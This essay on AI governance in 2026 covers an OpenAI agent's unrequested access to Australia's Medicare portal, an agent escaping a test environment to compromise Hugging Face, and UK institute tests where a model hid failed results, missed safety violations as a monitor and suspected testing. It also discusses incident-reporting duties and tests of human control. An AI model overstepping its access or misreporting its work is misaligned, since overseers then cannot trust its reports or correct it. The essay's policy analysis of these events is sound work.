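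OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

This was a limited failure of control. The agent did something nobody had asked it to do, and nobody noticed for weeks. There is no evidence that it resisted being stopped, so the incident was not a full loss of control.

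| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Prime minister's office and cyber coordinators learn of it | About 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Australian government was therefore responsible for part of the delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them for an incident like this one.

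### What Australian law could reach

Albanese said in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, 2026). By November the Guardian was reporting that the company would face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The wording of the law helps explain why. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, as summarised in AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*, a person commits an offence if they intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. This covers a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers. It fits the Medicare case badly, because an AI agent is not a person in law and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist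 asked whether OpenAI had technically broken the law.

The review recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would have to show what precautions the company took, which is easier than showing that somebody intended the break-in. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

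Even a better law would depend on Australia's leverage over foreign companies. The government can fine a company that does business in Australia, but it would need American help to bring a manager in San Francisco to trial. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that fines would work, saying such companies were so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough." The review advised the government to encourage frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain more leverage over them, but a smaller or poorer country would have much less to offer those companies.

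### What an international reporting duty would have changed

If an international agreement had required developers to warn an affected government within 72 hours of discovering an incident, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, because OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. If the agreement had also required each government to staff a contact point around the clock, most of the nine days lost in Canberra would have been avoided. Together the two requirements could have removed up to 35 of the 92 days.

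Reporting duties would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. The company found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs. Only a duty to monitor agents while they work could have shortened that delay, and developers would find such a duty much more burdensome than a duty to report.

Australia could impose a reporting duty on OpenAI by itself. An international duty would also protect countries that have no AI law, or whose markets are too small to make a developer obey one. It would also help governments notice patterns. In July, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. On 11 August, Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), issued a general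 warning to organisations that agents might exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". A month later, OpenAI told Australia about a real case in one of its own portals.

A reporting duty also has risks. Details of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker, so developers should warn the affected government first and others only after fixing the flaw. A duty to report every near miss to every government would also produce more reports than most could read.

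### The attack on Britain's welfare ministry

Much less is known about a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which reports his remarks, does not name an attacker or a model, or describe the damage.

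Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, since criminals have used other automated tools for decades. If investigators confirm that the attackers used AI, this will be a case of misuse rather than loss of control, and the right response will depend on which model they used. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block an abusive customer, but if the attackers downloaded the model, nobody could cut off their access and the ministry would have to rely on better defences.

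Most of the government's response was domestic. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government is also taking a bill through parliament that would require providers of essential services, such as health and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it has promised only to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services, such as those the welfare ministry provides.

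### The AI Security Institute's letter

The day before Burnham spoke, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute sent him a warning (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The evidence came from two companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic's figure is more informative because it measures how much of the work AI leads. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers used, and a company can use a great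 deal of AI without getting useful research from it.

De Zoete and Burnikell then argued that oversight may not keep up. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The UN panel had reached a similar view in July.

Their institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate the problem. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it checked transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when testers also showed it the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested. People can't read billions of runs, so developers are likely to need AI to check the work of other AI, and a model that does this poorly is a serious weakness.

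The directors wrote that "on the current course" capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". They did not claim that people had already lost control. Their evidence that AI is taking over AI research is stronger than their evidence that capabilities could outpace oversight. Monitoring could still improve enough to catch up, and automated research might help.

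If control might fail within a few years and a treaty takes just as long to negotiate, governments have to start negotiating while they are still highly uncertain whether they need one. Rishi Sunak made this argument from expected harm in 2023, and measurements of current models now support it.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

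1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The second and third are closest to ordinary regulation. A government could turn them into reporting deadlines and access rights for testers, and the Medicare breach is a good argument for both. The fourth is much vaguer. Governments disagree about who counts as a bad actor, and some would include journalists or opposition parties.

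Burnham also said AI's "future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public." He had spent part of the previous weekend questioning the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so he was most likely contrasting governments with companies.

The phrase echoes the accountability argument that democracies used in 2019 and 2020. It is hard to reconcile with the membership of the G20, which includes China and Saudi Arabia. If Burnham took it literally, he would have to exclude China, and therefore its frontier developers, or accept that an unelected government may help write the rules.

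### Human control as a rule that can be tested

Chinese and American leaders have also endorsed human control, mostly for nuclear weapons and military decisions. Human control is harder to apply to civilian AI, because a company's agents may take millions of small actions a day, and no person could approve each one. If a rule required approval anyway, employees would soon approve actions without reading them.

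Burnham's first guardrail combines three demands, and an inspector would have to test each separately.

| Demand | A possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want | Count how often it breaks instructions in realistic tasks | It may behave better when it suspects a test |
| People can tell when it goes wrong | Plant violations and record how many monitors find, and how fast | Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones |
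| People can step in | Order a stop without warning and time how long every copy takes to halt | Nobody can stop copies that others have downloaded |

If de Zoete and Burnikell are right that there is no known way to guarantee the first demand, no developer can currently prove that it meets that demand. A rule requiring proof would then amount to a ban on frontier models. Governments could instead set a maximum failure rate and lower it over time, since requiring only good intentions would change nothing.

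The second demand is more practical, but the standard would have to be high. If a company's agents do a million tasks a day and break a serious rule in one of every 100,000, they commit ten violations a day. A monitor that misses 19% of them would let through about two a day, or roughly 700 a year. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, which would exceed any sensible time limit.

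Governments would probably find a test of the third demand easiest to agree on, because it reveals little about how a model works. Two rival governments could each run stop drills and compare how long the shutdowns took. However, being able to stop a system helps only if somebody knows it needs stopping.

A rule would also have to specify which humans are in control. An agent that helps a criminal attack a bank is under human control, and so is one that helps a government track its critics. Requiring human control addresses malfunctions but does little about misuse, so rules on human rights and safeguards against misuse would still be necessary.

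### OpenAI's call for capability limits

On the day Burnham spoke, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

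The proposal treats the race between companies as an assurance game. The proposal conflicts with Burnham's principle because companies would set limits on a technology he wants elected governments to shape. An agreement may also benefit a leading company by keeping its competitors from overtaking it. Governments could address both problems by setting the limits themselves and having independent experts judge the safeguards.

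The companies would also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A company could then stay within the limit while its agents became far better at tasks such as breaking into computers.

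### International principles first, or a British law first

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

The first argument for this order is that a British law can set conditions for models sold in Britain but can't easily regulate a model that a company in California uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the Medicare agent. If Britain wrote detailed rules now and the G20 later agreed on different ones, companies would have to adapt twice and parliament would have to legislate again. A strict law might also persuade companies to invest elsewhere, or annoy the US government when Burnham needs its support.

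Critics can reply that waiting for other countries is a convenient excuse. Britain still lacks the rules that the government elected in 2024 promised. A G20 declaration wouldn't bind anyone, so Britain would need its own law to enforce the compact even if every member signed it. If leaders agreed at the end of 2027 and parliament then took a year to pass the law, Britain wouldn't have it until the end of 2028. By comparison, the share of Anthropic's research that AI led grew from under 1% to 26% in six months.

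British law can also reach more than the first argument suggests. A short law could require Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and any company selling frontier models in Britain to report serious incidents and give the AI Security Institute access for testing. Those duties would be compatible with almost any later international standard. Australia is taking this approach, planning its own law while PM&C recommends more international cooperation.

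The limits of national law are therefore a good reason to seek an agreement, but they do not justify postponing every domestic rule. Britain would lose little by passing a reporting duty now and leaving detailed technical limits until after the G20. Requiring prompt incident reports at home would also make it easier to ask other governments for them.

### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that a compact would be popular in principle. The University of Melbourne and KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). About three quarters thought that international laws should govern AI, slightly more than the share who wanted their own government to regulate it.

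This was a general question about who should regulate AI. Respondents did not have to say whether they would accept slower progress, higher prices or a rule that their own government opposed, and support usually falls when a question includes a drawback. The question also covered all of AI, so someone worried about fake videos and someone worried about loss of control could give the same answer.

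People disagree more about who should be in charge. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries which powers they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Agreement between the United States and China matters most for frontier AI, but fewer people trust either of them to regulate it than trust the EU. This is a reason to give independent experts a role in checking compliance.

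### The way to Miami

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, under the American presidency. Burnham has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before then, and has offered its expertise to other countries. Leaders will have at most a couple of weeks to study the details, so they can start negotiating in Miami but are unlikely to finish there.

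The American hosts are also sceptical. On 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers set out that week, left each country to set its own rules. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report of 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

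Burnham may be able to avoid the American objection, because his guardrails don't require a new international body. National institutes could do the independent checks and share results using common standards. But each government would then decide how strictly to check its own companies, and the public would have to trust the governments with the most to lose from a failed test.

The autumn's events give Chatham House's argument only limited support. Australia announced plans for a regulator and new offences less than two months after the breach became public, so the incident sped up national action. The breach is harder to credit for Britain's international proposal, because *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that Burnham was already planning to broker an agreement. Albanese described the breach in a UN speech about a day later,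 according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that these incidents were too small to be the kind of crisis they meant. That is probably true, but it makes their argument hard to disprove, since anyone can explain a lack of agreement by saying the disaster wasn't bad enough. Their advice to prepare in advance has better support. Britain had set up its institute in 2023, so it had specialists who could test a new model and brief the prime minister within weeks of its release, while in Australia a warning about a new kind of incident sat in a public inbox.
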